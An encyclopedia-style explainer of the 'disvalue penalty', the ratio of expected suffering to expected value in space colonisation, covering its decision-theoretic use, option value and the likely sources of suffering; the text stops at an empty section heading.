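# The disvalue penalty: weighing expected suffering against expected value in long-run expansion

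## What the disvalue penalty is and where the idea comes from

The disvalue penalty is the ratio of the disvalue an agent expects to cause to the value it expects to create if it expands into new territory without taking precautions. An agent is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a machine. The term comes from Jim Buhler's *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Buhler asked which values would prevail if several groups raced to colonise space. He suspected that anyone who minds suffering would be at a disadvantage in that race, and he attributed the disadvantage to this ratio.

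### Value, disvalue and expectation

Value is whatever an agent thinks makes the world better, and disvalue is whatever it thinks makes the world worse. In writing about space colonisation, these are usually something like pleasure and suffering, though neither has to be. Disvalue is more than a lack of value. An empty planet has neither, while a planet with a million contented inhabitants and a thousand in agony has both. Subtracting one from the other at the outset would hide the suffering of the thousand.

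Nobody who sets out to settle other stars knows how it will turn out, so the agent has to work with expectations. The expected value of a plan is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Take a plan with a 90% chance of going well and creating 1,100 units of value, and a 10% chance of going badly and creating only 100. Its expected value is 990 + 10 = 1,000. Expected disvalue works the same way. If the plan causes 50 units of suffering when it goes well and 1,550 when it goes badly, the expected disvalue is 45 + 155 = 200. Writing δ for the disvalue penalty,

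δ = expected disvalue ÷ expected value = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2.

More than three quarters of the expected suffering comes from the one case in ten that goes badly. The agent also has to average suffering and value across the cases before dividing one by the other. If it worked out the ratio for each case and then averaged the ratios, it would get about 1.6, because the bad case has so little value to divide by, and that figure would not be the suffering per unit of value for the plan as a whole. "Expected value" in this formula covers only the good things created. In everyday use the phrase often means what is left after subtracting the bad things, which would count the suffering twice here.

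Buhler doesn't use a symbol for the penalty and writes only of what agents would "predict", without saying how they should handle uncertainty. One way to make the idea exact is to treat the prediction as a ratio of two expectations. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

Althaus and Gloor (2019), in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, complain that discussions of humanity's future tend to focus on extinction or utopia, as if survival guaranteed a good result. They point to another possibility, that colonising space produces astronomical amounts of suffering. Such risks are called "s-risks". Before the term existed, Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thought space colonisation was more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values shaped the process. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* gives one reason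 why this could happen, which is that more computing power brings more ability to create suffering on a vast scale, whatever else it makes possible.

### Two groups after the same stars

Buhler's story has only two kinds of agent. Some value things like pleasure and disvalue suffering, which he calls having humane values. The others, whom he calls positive utilitarians, value things like pleasure but disvalue nothing. The second label can mislead, because ordinary utilitarians count suffering against an outcome and so belong in the humane group. A positive utilitarian in Buhler's sense would regret torture only because it took the place of pleasure.

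Both groups want the same territory, which could be a planet, a solar system or all the space they could ever reach. The humane group estimates the most stars it could settle and how much value it could create there. It also knows that having the power to create that much value raises s-risks in absolute terms. If it optimised only for value and ignored suffering, it would expect to cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value, so its disvalue penalty is x/10. Buhler requires only that x is above zero. He sets the units so that one unit of value outweighs one unit of suffering in the group's own judgement, which means x already includes any special weight the group gives to suffering. If x is 2, the penalty is 0.2, the same as for the plan above.

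The positive utilitarians have a penalty of 0 because they don't count suffering, so by their own accounting they can start colonising right away. They would not necessarily cause less suffering than the humane group. They might build the same ships and run the same factories, and an observer from the humane group might put their x at 2 as well, or at 20.

So the humane group, unlike its rivals, has a reason to spend time and resources on avoiding suffering and on asking whether it should colonise at all. Buhler infers that competition would, other things equal, favour the rivals, and he calls this selection effect the Upside-focused Colonist Curse. Even an agent alone in the universe would have a disvalue penalty, so the penalty does not depend on the curse.

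### An amount or a ratio

The post contains two definitions of the penalty. Buhler first defines it as the amount of disvalue an agent would have to be responsible for to bring about the most value it can. A few paragraphs later, Buhler defines it as the ratio x/10 and explains that "a high ratio means a heavy penalty".

The ratio is the better choice, mainly because an amount grows with the territory. Suppose two civilisations have the same values and technology, but one can reach a thousand stars and the other a million. If the penalty were an amount, the second civilisation's would be a thousand times larger, though it has no more reason for caution per star. An amount is also hard to interpret without knowing the value it is weighed against. Two hundred units of suffering would outweigh the benefits of a project with 150 units of value, but would be a small drawback in one with a million.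 Agents who value different things also have no common unit for comparing amounts, but each can divide its own disvalue by its own value to get a number without units.

The two definitions can also differ because of the words "have to". Suppose careless expansion yields 1,000 units of value and 200 of suffering, and a simple change of plan would cut the suffering to 150 without reducing the value. The agent only *has to* cause 150 units of suffering to get the maximum value, so Buhler's amount would be 150. His ratio would be 200/1,000, because it describes an agent that ignores suffering. This difference disappears if every precaution reduces value at least a little, because the plan with the most value then includes no precautions. Buhler seems to have had that case in mind, because his whole account assumes a trade-off between creating value and preventing suffering.

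An AI-generated abstract of Buhler's post, in an online bibliography, gives a third version, describing the penalty as the amount of disvalue an agent "would tolerate" in pursuit of maximum value. This is backwards. The positive utilitarians would tolerate any amount of suffering, and their penalty is zero. An agent that minds suffering more will tolerate less of it and have a heavier penalty.

### What the ratio counts

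The penalty is subjective because it depends on the agent's values, which determine what counts as disvalue, and on its beliefs, which determine how much disvalue it expects. Two civilisations could agree completely about how bad suffering is and still have different penalties because one thinks accidents are more likely. Either could be wrong about the risk. A civilisation that had never considered some way its machines might suffer would have a lower penalty than a better-informed one without being any safer. The penalty reflects an agent's reasons, so it can be a poor guide to how much harm the agent will do.

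The penalty also describes expansion without precautions, which makes it easy to misread as a forecast. Agents with a heavy penalty have the strongest motive to take precautions, and may then cause very little suffering. A group with a penalty of 0.5 that takes precautions could leave behind a better galaxy than a group with a penalty of 0.05 that takes none.

For the same reason, the penalty differs from the burden of taking precautions. Buhler likens the penalty to the "alignment tax", the extra effort and resources needed to make an AI system behave as its developers intend when a rival could build a less safe one with fewer. The heavier either burden is, he argues, the harder it is to win the race. The comparison captures the competitive pressure but conflates two quantities. The alignment tax is the burden of taking precautions, while the disvalue penalty is the harm that precautions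 would be meant to reduce. A group with a large penalty might find a remedy that barely slows it down, while another with a small penalty might be able to reduce it only by not expanding at all. How far either group falls behind depends on how much its precautions slow it down as well as on δ.

Finally, the ratio includes only disvalue for which the agent would be responsible. Buhler counts indirect responsibility, so the ratio includes harm from a war that the agent's expansion provokes as well as harm caused by the agent's own machines. It excludes suffering that would have happened anyway, such as on a planet the agent never touched. He suggests that humane agents may care more about suffering they create than about suffering they fail to prevent, which would fit this way of counting.

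This restriction leaves out the possibility that a humane civilisation that spread widely might relieve suffering it didn't cause, such as that of wild animals on other planets. Buhler acknowledges this but thinks it is the smaller effect, because causing suffering is far easier than reducing the suffering other civilisations cause. He may be right, but his argument is about the net effect of expansion on suffering, and he defines the penalty as a gross figure. Relieving suffering therefore doesn't reduce the fraction's numerator, and an agent who cares about relief has to count it elsewhere.

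### Bob, who dislikes trees

Buhler claims that anyone who disvalues anything has a disvalue penalty, not only agents with something like humane values. His example is Bob, who values buildings and disvalues trees. Bob seems able to expand without producing anything he disvalues, because space contains no trees and he does not plan to take any with him.

Buhler sees two ways Bob's expansion could go wrong. The first is through error or value drift, which is a gradual change in what Bob or his successors want. Either could produce a near miss, an outcome close to the intended one that goes wrong in a way that produces great disvalue. For example, a garbled instruction might leave Bob's machines planting trees when they should be building. The second is through conflict. Bob may not be the only powerful agent, and the further he spreads, the more likely he is to come into conflict with others,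 which could bring about the things the parties disvalue. For example, a rival who knew that Bob disvalues trees might threaten to plant a forest.

It is easy to show that Bob's penalty is above zero, because even a tiny probability of unwanted trees is enough. But the penalty could be as small as one in a trillion, and Bob could ignore that. Buhler makes a stronger claim, that in general an agent cannot increase its ability to create what it values without a non-trivial increase in the risk of what it disvalues. The two mechanisms make this plausible but don't show how large the penalty is, and it is hard to believe that Bob's is large.

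Buhler thinks the disvalue penalty may well be larger for suffering than for trees in the Bob example, and gives three reasons. First, negative reinforcement, which is learning driven by something unpleasant, may be useful for many tasks, so an expanding civilisation could have practical motives for creating minds that suffer. Trees have no comparable use in the example. Second, suffering is much closer to pleasure than trees are to buildings in the space of all the things one could create. A small mistake could be enough to make minds that were meant to feel good feel bad instead. Third, the technology that lets a civilisation create value might also empower sadists, or people who believe in retribution, to create suffering on purpose, whereas hardly anyone would want to create trees to distress Bob.

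All three reasons concern how likely suffering is and how much of it there would be. None of them depends on suffering being morally worse than other bad things, so an agent that gave it extra weight would apply an even larger penalty. The arguments are informal, and Buhler assigns them no probabilities.

### Where the term stands

Buhler introduced the disvalue penalty on 10 July 2023, in the fourth of five posts in *What values will control the Future?* (2023), a sequence that began that March. The third post had set out the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, the claim that values which favour expansion will be over-represented among the agents that control most resources. "Grabby" here means inclined and able to take over new territory quickly. Buhler used the penalty to apply that thesis to one value, concern about suffering, and did little more with it. The post contains no estimate of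 x for any real or imagined civilisation, and no rule for how heavy a penalty must be before it should change a decision.

The curse has received slightly more attention than the ratio. The EA Forum wiki has an entry on it, *Upside-focused Colonist Curse*, which credits Buhler, defines the curse without using the ratio, and says it is unclear whether the effect is significant next to other forces. People have continued to write about the same danger in other terms. Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book-length critique of space colonisation, includes an argument for waiting that needs no ratio. Peppiatt's principle is that one should not take an effectively irreversible step now if it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic disvalue, if nobody can yet reliably prevent that disvalue, and if postponing the step would forgo no comparable benefit. Applying the principle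 does not require knowing the size of the disvalue.

Buhler's interests have since moved towards deep uncertainty about our influence on the long-term future, the subject of his later sequence *On Cluelessness*. This uncertainty also applies to the penalty. In a comment on the forum, he still holds that, all else equal, there is a selection effect against caring about suffering among grabby civilisations. But he adds that all else is not equal, and calls himself clueless about whether an alien civilisation in our place would be better or worse. He means that his credence is too indeterminate for him to compute the expected value of reducing the risk of human extinction, not that it is 50%. In more recent comments, he asks whether one precise set of moral weights is any less arbitrary than equally precise alternatives.

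None of these comments revises the disvalue penalty or uses the term, but the same difficulty applies to it, because δ is a ratio of two expectations about galaxy-scale events and includes a moral weight. An agent as uncertain as Buhler now says he is would struggle to give a single figure for δ. It might have only a range, which could run from negligible to prohibitive.

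## How the ratio enters an expected-value decision

An agent that could settle on a single figure for δ would need only a little arithmetic to act on it. The simplest case is an agent with no rivals that is risk-neutral, meaning that it adds up expected value, subtracts expected disvalue and doesn't care how widely the possible outcomes are spread. (Agents that do care about the spread need other rules.) Suppose also that one unit of value exactly offsets one unit of disvalue in its own judgement, and that any territory it doesn't take stays empty. Call its expected value V and its expected disvalue D. Since D = δV, expanding without precautions is worth

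V − D = V − δV = V(1 − δ).

Staying home is worth zero, so unprotected expansion is better only if the penalty δ is below 1. If V is 1,000 units, a penalty of 0.2 leaves a net value of 800 units, and a penalty of 1.5 leaves a net loss of 500.

Buhler doesn't state this rule, but it follows from his ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, use the same subtraction to ask whether humanity's survival is good. They subtract the disvalue that space colonisation would create from the value, and call people optimists or pessimists according to whether the ratio of value to disvalue, the inverse of δ, is above or below 1. They also start by assuming that the universe would otherwise stay empty, but drop this assumption later.

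The penalty adds nothing to expected-value theory. An agent that knows V and D can subtract D from V without calculating their ratio. δ summarises only one part of that calculation and leaves out the size of the project. A small settlement with V = 10 and δ = 0.1 is worth 9 units, while a large one with V = 1,000 and δ = 0.4 is worth 600, so an agent that always picked the plan with the lowest penalty would often pick badly. The ratio is more useful for working out what share of the value the disvalue cancels, and therefore how much an agent could give up to reduce it.

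### When caution is worth its cost

Suppose precautions use up a fraction c of the whole project and remove a fraction r of the disvalue. If an agent spends a tenth of its ships, energy and time on safety, it ends up with a project nine-tenths the size. Value and disvalue both shrink by a tenth, and the safety work then removes a fraction r of the disvalue that is left. Cautious expansion is worth

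(1 − c) × V × (1 − δ + δr).

When δ is below 1, the alternative is careless expansion, worth V(1 − δ). Caution is better when

c < δr ÷ (1 − δ + δr).

The plan with 1,000 units of value and 200 of disvalue shows where this comes from. It is worth 800 units without precautions. If precautions removed half the disvalue without reducing the value, it would be worth 900. The agent could therefore give up as many as 100 of those 900 units, or about 11%, and still do at least as well as it would without precautions. In the formula, the numerator is the disvalue that the precautions remove, and the denominator is what the plan would be worth if they removed it without reducing the value.

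| Penalty (δ) | Highest cost worth paying to remove half the disvalue | Highest cost worth paying to remove nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% |
| 1.5 | anything short of the whole project | anything short of the whole project |
| 3 | stay home | anything short of the whole project |

At low penalties the limit is close to δ times r, so an agent with a penalty of 0.01 shouldn't spend more than about half a percent of its project on halving the disvalue. For a project spanning a billion stars, that is five million stars' worth of resources, which would support a great deal of safety research. A low penalty rules out precautions that slow everything down by a tenth, but it still allows those that require a large, fixed amount of resources.

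If precautions were perfect, r would be 1 and the limit would be δ. So a penalty of up to 1 is the largest share of the project that the agent would sacrifice to remove all the disvalue.

### Expand, expand carefully or stay home

An agent with a penalty above 1 wouldn't choose careless expansion in any case, so it should compare caution with staying home. Precautions leave a fraction 1 − r of the original disvalue, and careful expansion is worth more than nothing as long as (1 − r)δ is below 1. That gives three regimes:

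- If δ is below 1, the agent should expand, and should take precautions if they are cheap enough.
- If δ is between 1 and 1/(1 − r), it should expand only with precautions.
- If δ is above 1/(1 − r), it should stay home.

The middle regime runs from 1 to 2 if precautions remove half the disvalue, from 1 to 10 if they remove 90%, and from 1 to 100 if they remove 99%. So for an agent with a heavy penalty, the decision depends as much on r as on δ, and r may be even harder to estimate. Estimating it requires forecasting how well safeguards would work in places nobody has visited, possibly long after their designers had died. An agent with a penalty of 5 that thinks its safeguards remove 90% of the disvalue will expand, but if they actually remove 70%, expanding is a mistake.

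The cost c drops out of the middle regime because the precautions were assumed to shrink the whole project in proportion, and a smaller version of something worth doing is still worth doing. Other precautions might reduce only the value, for example if an agent had to give up part of the space it meant for happy settlers while the machines that could suffer kept running at full scale. The largest c the agent should accept is then δr when the penalty is below 1, and 1 − (1 − r)δ when it is above 1.

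With r at 0.5, an agent with a penalty of 0.5 would give up at most 25% of its value for the precautions. This limit peaks at 50% for a penalty of 1, where the agent is indifferent between expanding without precautions and not expanding. At a penalty of 1.5 it is back to 25%, because the disvalue that remains after the precautions leaves little net value to give up. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't always make an agent willing to give up more for the same precautions.

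### How far to expand

So far the choice has been between the whole project and nothing, but a civilisation can also stop partway. For that decision it needs the marginal ratio, which is the extra disvalue from the next bit of expansion divided by the extra value from it, rather than the average ratio δ, which is total disvalue divided by total value.

The average and marginal ratios of disvalue to value can be far apart. Suppose each million stars adds one unit of value, while disvalue grows faster than the territory because distant colonies are harder to supervise and more likely to run into someone else. If the disvalue from n million stars is n²/20, the average ratio is n/20 and the marginal ratio is n/10. The net gain peaks at 10 million stars, where the marginal ratio reaches 1 and the agent has 10 units of value and 5 of disvalue, a net gain of 5. At 16 million stars the average ratio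 is 0.8, so the agent might think it was still doing well, but the net gain has fallen to 3.2. At 20 million stars the average ratio reaches 1 and the net gain is zero.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose that developing the technology causes 6 units of disvalue before anyone leaves, and that every million stars settled after that adds one unit of value and only 0.1 of disvalue. Settling 5 million stars would then have an average ratio of 1.3, which is worse than not expanding at all, but settling 10 million would bring the ratio down to 0.7 and be worthwhile. Once the 6 units of disvalue have occurred, they should no longer affect the decision, so an agent that had settled only 5 million stars should keep expanding despite its high average ratio.

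Comparisons between precautions need the same care. Suppose the penalty is 0.3. A basic safeguard gives up 5% of the project and removes half the disvalue, while a thorough one gives up 20% and removes 90% of the disvalue. With neither safeguard, the project's net value is 0.70V. The thorough safeguard raises it to about 0.78V, but the basic one raises it to about 0.81V. The thorough safeguard's further reduction in disvalue doesn't make up for the extra 15% of the project it gives up.

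Health economists have a standard version of this problem. *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* includes a made-up example in which one treatment programme costs $145,000 and gains 150 years of life, at $967 a year, and another costs $300,000 and gains 250, at $1,200 a year. Switching to the more expensive programme adds $155,000 and 100 years, so each extra year costs $1,550. A health service willing to pay up to $1,300 for a year of life would accept the more expensive programme if it looked only at the average cost per year, but it would be overpaying for the extra 100 years.

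A commenter under *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, a forum post about estimating cost-effectiveness, argues that what ultimately matters is total effect minus total cost, and that ratios are mostly useful for decisions at the margin. For the disvalue penalty, this means that δ can help an agent decide whether a given plan is better than nothing, but not where to stop.

### Dividing before or after averaging

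The penalty is the expected disvalue divided by the expected value, E[D]/E[V]. Using E[D/V], the average of the ratios from each case, can reverse the decision.

Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of creating 100 units of value and no disvalue, and a 1% chance of creating 1 unit of value and 1,000 of disvalue. The expected value is 99.01 and the expected disvalue is 10, so δ is about 0.10 and the plan is worth about 89 units on balance. The ratio of disvalue to value is 0 in the good case and 1,000 in the bad one, so the average ratio is 10. An agent that used this average instead of δ would decide not to expand and forgo the expected 89 units.

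Averaging the ratios can also make expansion look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 10 units of value and no disvalue, and a 10% chance of 100 units of value and 300 of disvalue. The average of the ratios is 0.3, which looks safe. But the expected value is 19 and the expected disvalue is 30, so δ is about 1.6 and the agent should stay home unless it can take precautions. The average is misleading because it ignores how much larger the outcome is in the bad case. This pattern may be the more worrying one for space colonisation, if the civilisations that spread furthest also have the least control over what they build.

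An expansion could also fail so badly that it produced suffering and nothing of value. Its ratio would then divide by zero and be infinite, as would any average that includes it. Another commenter under *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* notes that this problem is very common in cost-effectiveness estimates, where there is nearly always some chance of no effect.

Medical researchers faced the same question when they began adding uncertainty to their models. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compared the average ratio of cost to effect with the ratio of average cost to average effect. They showed that the ratio of averages follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, and that averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

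A case in the forum discussion seems to point the other way. A donor has $100 for bednets. One charity sells them at $1 each, and another will charge either $0.50 or $1.50 with equal probability. The expected price is the same, but the second charity is the better choice because it would supply either 200 nets or about 67, an average of 133. The confusion comes from treating the price of a net as the cost. The donor spends $100 either way, and both methods give the same answer when they use total spending and total nets. An agent working out its penalty should likewise use totals for the whole plan, because an average rate of suffering per star will give the wrong penalty if the rate tends to be higher or lower when the agent settles more stars.

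### Finding out first

An agent may be uncertain about δ itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its penalty is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 3, and that V is the same in both cases. Its overall penalty is 0.48, comfortably below 1. Expanding now is worth

0.9 × 0.8V + 0.1 × (−2V) = 0.52V.

If the choice were between expanding now and never expanding, it should expand. But if it could learn the true penalty first, it would expand at 0.2 and stay home at 3. This plan is worth 0.9 × 0.8V = 0.72V, compared with 0.52V for expanding now. Since 0.52 is about 72% of 0.72, waiting is better unless the delay loses more than about 28% of the value. The actual loss depends on how fast the reachable territory is disappearing.

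Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to land that someone could develop or leave wild, as did Henry the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple example with a forest. Clearing it for farmland can't be undone, but an owner who keeps it today can still clear it later. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Leaving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, while an owner who commits today to keeping the forest forever would get only 60 in the bad case.

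This holds even if the owner does not dislike risk. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove the result for someone who maximises expected benefits, and estimate the option value in a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of maize that grows in the Mexican state of Jalisco. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at less than $0.8 billion, but the option value was still about $0.33 billion because there was some chance that research would reveal a very useful crop. By their calculation, developing the land is justified only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least $0.33 billion.

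The gain from waiting can be defined in more than one way. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the value of learning, given that one waits. Suppose our agent loses 10% of everything by waiting. Waiting and learning is worth about 0.65V, and waiting without learning is worth about 0.47V, so the option value is 0.18V. But the agent could have expanded at once for 0.52V, so the net benefit of waiting is only about 0.13V. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, derives the exact relation between these quantities and explains that the Arrow and Fisher tradition uses the value of learning, whereas the theory of business investment uses the net value of waiting. The agent needs the net value to decide whether to launch the ships, because the option value of 0.18V leaves out the loss from delay.

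Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a perfect expected-value calculation would already include option value, since it would cover every later decision the agent might take. They discuss option value separately only because it is easy to overlook. The rule that δ must be below 1 leaves it out completely, because that rule compares going now with never going.

### When waiting teaches an agent something

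The OECD says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often gradually reduces the benefits and sometimes means missing the opportunity entirely, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. Both acting and waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example of climate policy, acting early commits money that can't be recovered, while acting late commits the planet to warming. A civilisation that delays settling other stars might find that some of them have moved permanently out of reach.

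Learning the penalty is also useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the agent with the uncertain penalty discovers a safeguard that reduces the project's value by 5% and removes 90% of the disvalue. Expanding now with the safeguard has an expected value of about 0.90V, compared with 0.72V for waiting to learn the penalty and then acting without the safeguard. With the safeguard, the agent should expand whether its penalty is 0.2 or 3, so learning which it is would be worth nothing. Good precautions are therefore a partial substitute for waiting, and an agent that has them may have little reason to wait.

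Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning doesn't depend on developing the land, which is reasonable if the learning comes from botanists studying the plants. This is less obviously true of colonising space, where some risks, such as whether distant settlements keep their founders' values, may be impossible to study without founding a settlement. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial, and partial development could be very helpful to a would-be coloniser. If settling 1% of the territory were enough to reveal the true penalty, the agent would expect 0.52V on that 1% and 0.72V on the rest, or about 0.718V overall. It would keep almost the whole benefit of waiting, apart from what is lost through the delay. But the settlers would have to stop if the penalty proved too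 high, and a pilot colony that could build its own ships might not.

### Who gets to use the option

The same worry applies to an agent that waits at home. After a few years, the people who chose to delay can still make the decision, but after a thousand years it falls to whoever is in charge by then, who might not care about the answer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz dispute a popular argument for preventing human extinction, that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to colonise space if it looks like a bad idea. They agree that our descendants will probably know more, but deciding against colonisation also takes decent values, a willingness to act on them despite strong economic incentives, and enough coordination to stop every group from leaving. People who could manage all that would probably have colonised space fairly humanely. They argue that most of the expected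 disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option not to colonise.

They illustrate this with made-up numbers. They assume that, after ideal reflection, we would be equally likely to hold a disvalue-focused view, on which preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones, or a more balanced view. They also assume that the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent actors or to good ones, who share the values we would reach. The table gives the net value of colonising space in each case.

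| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide to stay home |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, an improvement of 2.5. If the indifferent actors also always stayed home when colonisation would do more harm than good, the average would be 25. The option therefore provides less than a tenth of the improvement it would provide if all actors used it well, and it leaves the −100 outcome unchanged.

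Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the question. When the value of the future had a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. If that range came from a bell curve centred on zero, an agent that always learned the truth and acted on it would gain about 0.22. They call the option value "probably fairly moderate", which seems right, since 0.07 is small relative to the range but not negligible.

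Lukas Gloor puts the point more strongly in a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. He says that leaving the decision to later generations helps only when careful and compassionate people are already in control, which is when help is least needed. He still gives option value some weight, partly because our descendants may learn things that change how we should think about the risks. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, adds that if settlement began before people had finished reflecting, the distances between the new civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate.

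To add the objection to the earlier example, let q be the probability that, if the penalty is 3, whoever is in charge after the wait will discover this and stay home. Waiting is then worth 0.52V + 0.2qV, before subtracting any loss from delay. If q is 1, waiting is worthwhile up to the 28% limit found above. If q is 0.5, the limit falls to about 16%, and if q is 0.1, it is under 4%. If q is 0, the agent gains nothing by waiting, because the successors would expand whatever they learned.

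The decision depends on q in the bad case. An agent might be 90% sure that its successors will be thoughtful and still have a low q, if the futures in which they aren't thoughtful are the same futures in which the penalty turns out to be 3. The objection rests on this correlation, which is plausible because indifference to suffering is one of the things that would make a lot of suffering likely. The correlation is weaker if the uncertainty is of another kind, such as whether machines of a certain type can suffer. The answer to that question has little to do with who is in charge when it is found. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar distinction. They think there is more option value for someone whose doubts are mainly about which moral view is correct, and none for someone whose doubts are about whether future agents will be altruistic at all.

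A commenter under *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the option is worth most when the person who keeps it open will also be the one who uses it, and that humanity as a whole is a very different agent from any one person. Even a single person could become selfish or lose their ideals before then. An agent planning a long wait would therefore have reason to use some of that time to raise q, perhaps by deciding in advance what evidence would count against expanding and making that evidence hard for its successors to ignore.

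## Where the suffering would come from and how large the ratio might be

To work out its penalty, an agent has to know how expansion could lead to suffering and how much happiness would come with it. The factual part of the question is the suffering ratio, s, the number of units of suffering per unit of happiness of equal intensity and duration. An agent that gives suffering extra moral weight multiplies s by that weight to get δ. For an agent that weighs the two equally, δ equals s.

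Five routes from expansion to suffering recur in the literature. They have different triggers, and some would be much easier to block than others.

### Conflict with other agents

In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued that colonising space would lead to endless war. Ćirković (2019) summarises the argument before attacking it in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. In Torres's view, settlers on different worlds would become many species with their own cultures, politics and religions. With nobody strong enough to keep the peace, they would either fight or live in constant fear of fighting. Torres takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people need a powerful state to protect them from one another.

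Distance makes such a state hard to build. Drawing on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, Kevin Kohler estimates that a government can't function if its messages take more than about three months to arrive or its armies more than about six. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, infers from Kohler's analysis that the governable region reaches roughly six light-months from its centre. Mars is well inside that region, but the nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so the danger would begin with the first interstellar colony. The number of possible quarrels could then grow faster than the number of settlements, since 10 settlements make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Most distant pairs, however, would never meet.

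Ćirković thinks interstellar war would be very rare. He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in logistics and reconnaissance, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Attackers who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. He also dismisses weapons that destroy galaxies, calculating that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than the complete conversion of 3,000 Suns would release. He is less convincing when he says that aggression comes from natural selection and that post-biological civilisations should outgrow it. Machines that copy themselves and compete for resources would also be subject to selection.

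Agents can threaten each other even when moving armies is difficult. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) gives the example of an agent that threatens to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. The agent needs only a radio signal and a computer at home. Anthis adds that agents may rarely need to carry out such threats, and that they can protect themselves by committing in advance never to give in. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this kind of blackmail to use few resources because it leaves everyone worse off.

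Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible. Ćirković replies that humanity's descendants will diversify even if they stay on Earth, so the same argument would justify suppressing diversity at home. He objects that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to suppress diversity, and that suppressing it might cause more suffering than allowing it. If he is right, some of the conflict would happen even without expansion, and an agent shouldn't count that part in its ratio.

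### Near misses

The error behind a near miss could be a copying fault, sabotage or a gradual drift in values. Tomasik doubts that a civilisation could keep its goals stable through major changes to its own design. He cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that competition from aliens could make this worse, because even an AI with no rivals on Earth might have to build more powerful successors before verifying that they shared its goals.

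Most errors of this kind wouldn't produce much suffering directly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that values which drift at random are far more likely to become indifferent to ours than opposed to them, because there are so many possible preferences. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and has no particular aversion to flourishing life. But an agent that nearly shared our values, and meant to fill space with happy minds, would already have built the machinery for producing intense experiences when something went wrong, so in this respect goals close to ours may be more dangerous than alien ones.

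How far the harm spreads depends on when the error occurs. If the fault is in the original design, every settlement inherits it. If errors arise independently in each settlement with the same probability, the expected suffering is the same, but the settlements are very unlikely to all go wrong together. Testing the machinery before copying it would therefore be a good precaution, and probably easier than fixing a million settlements later. Testing wouldn't catch a slow change in values that everyone involved approved of.

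### Minds that suffer while being useful

Suffering could also be a by-product of work. Tomasik imagines a civilisation that simulates evolution on many planets to learn what aliens might be like, invents animals to study, and plays out battles in detail to plan for war. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel pain. "Suffering subroutines", components of larger programs that learn from something like reward and punishment, might feel pain too. This could happen without cruelty or even an interest in minds. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would still need scientists, engineers and experiments, so it might cause suffering this way too.

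The amount of suffering would grow with the energy available. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and living things capture only a little of that. A civilisation that harvested whole stars could run far more computation than any biosphere does, and Tomasik expects suffering to multiply with it unless the computation contained very little suffering. However, happiness might multiply just as fast, and the ratio s would then stay the same however many stars were harvested.

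The size of s would depend partly on how digital minds feel by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, drawing on Carl Shulman's ideas, give several reasons why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals escape from pain quickly but linger over food, so pain has less time to produce the same learning. A single injury can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Animals also get bored, because enjoying one thing indefinitely would hurt their chances of survival. Someone designing a digital mind from scratch would not have to copy these traits.

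Brauner and Grosse-Holz think designers could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern would prevent much of the suffering. That would be wrong if suffering were very important for doing the work well. Designers would also need to know which systems can suffer and have a reason to care. Anthis expects many future minds to be small, strange and politically powerless, and people have shown very little concern for such minds so far.

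Ćirković complains that Torres describes the agony that simulations might contain but ignores their benefits. This is a fair objection to any estimate of s that counts only suffering. But he goes too far when he says that the benefits would make up for the suffering even on the most suffering-averse moral theories, because some of those theories give happiness no weight.

### Wild animals on new worlds

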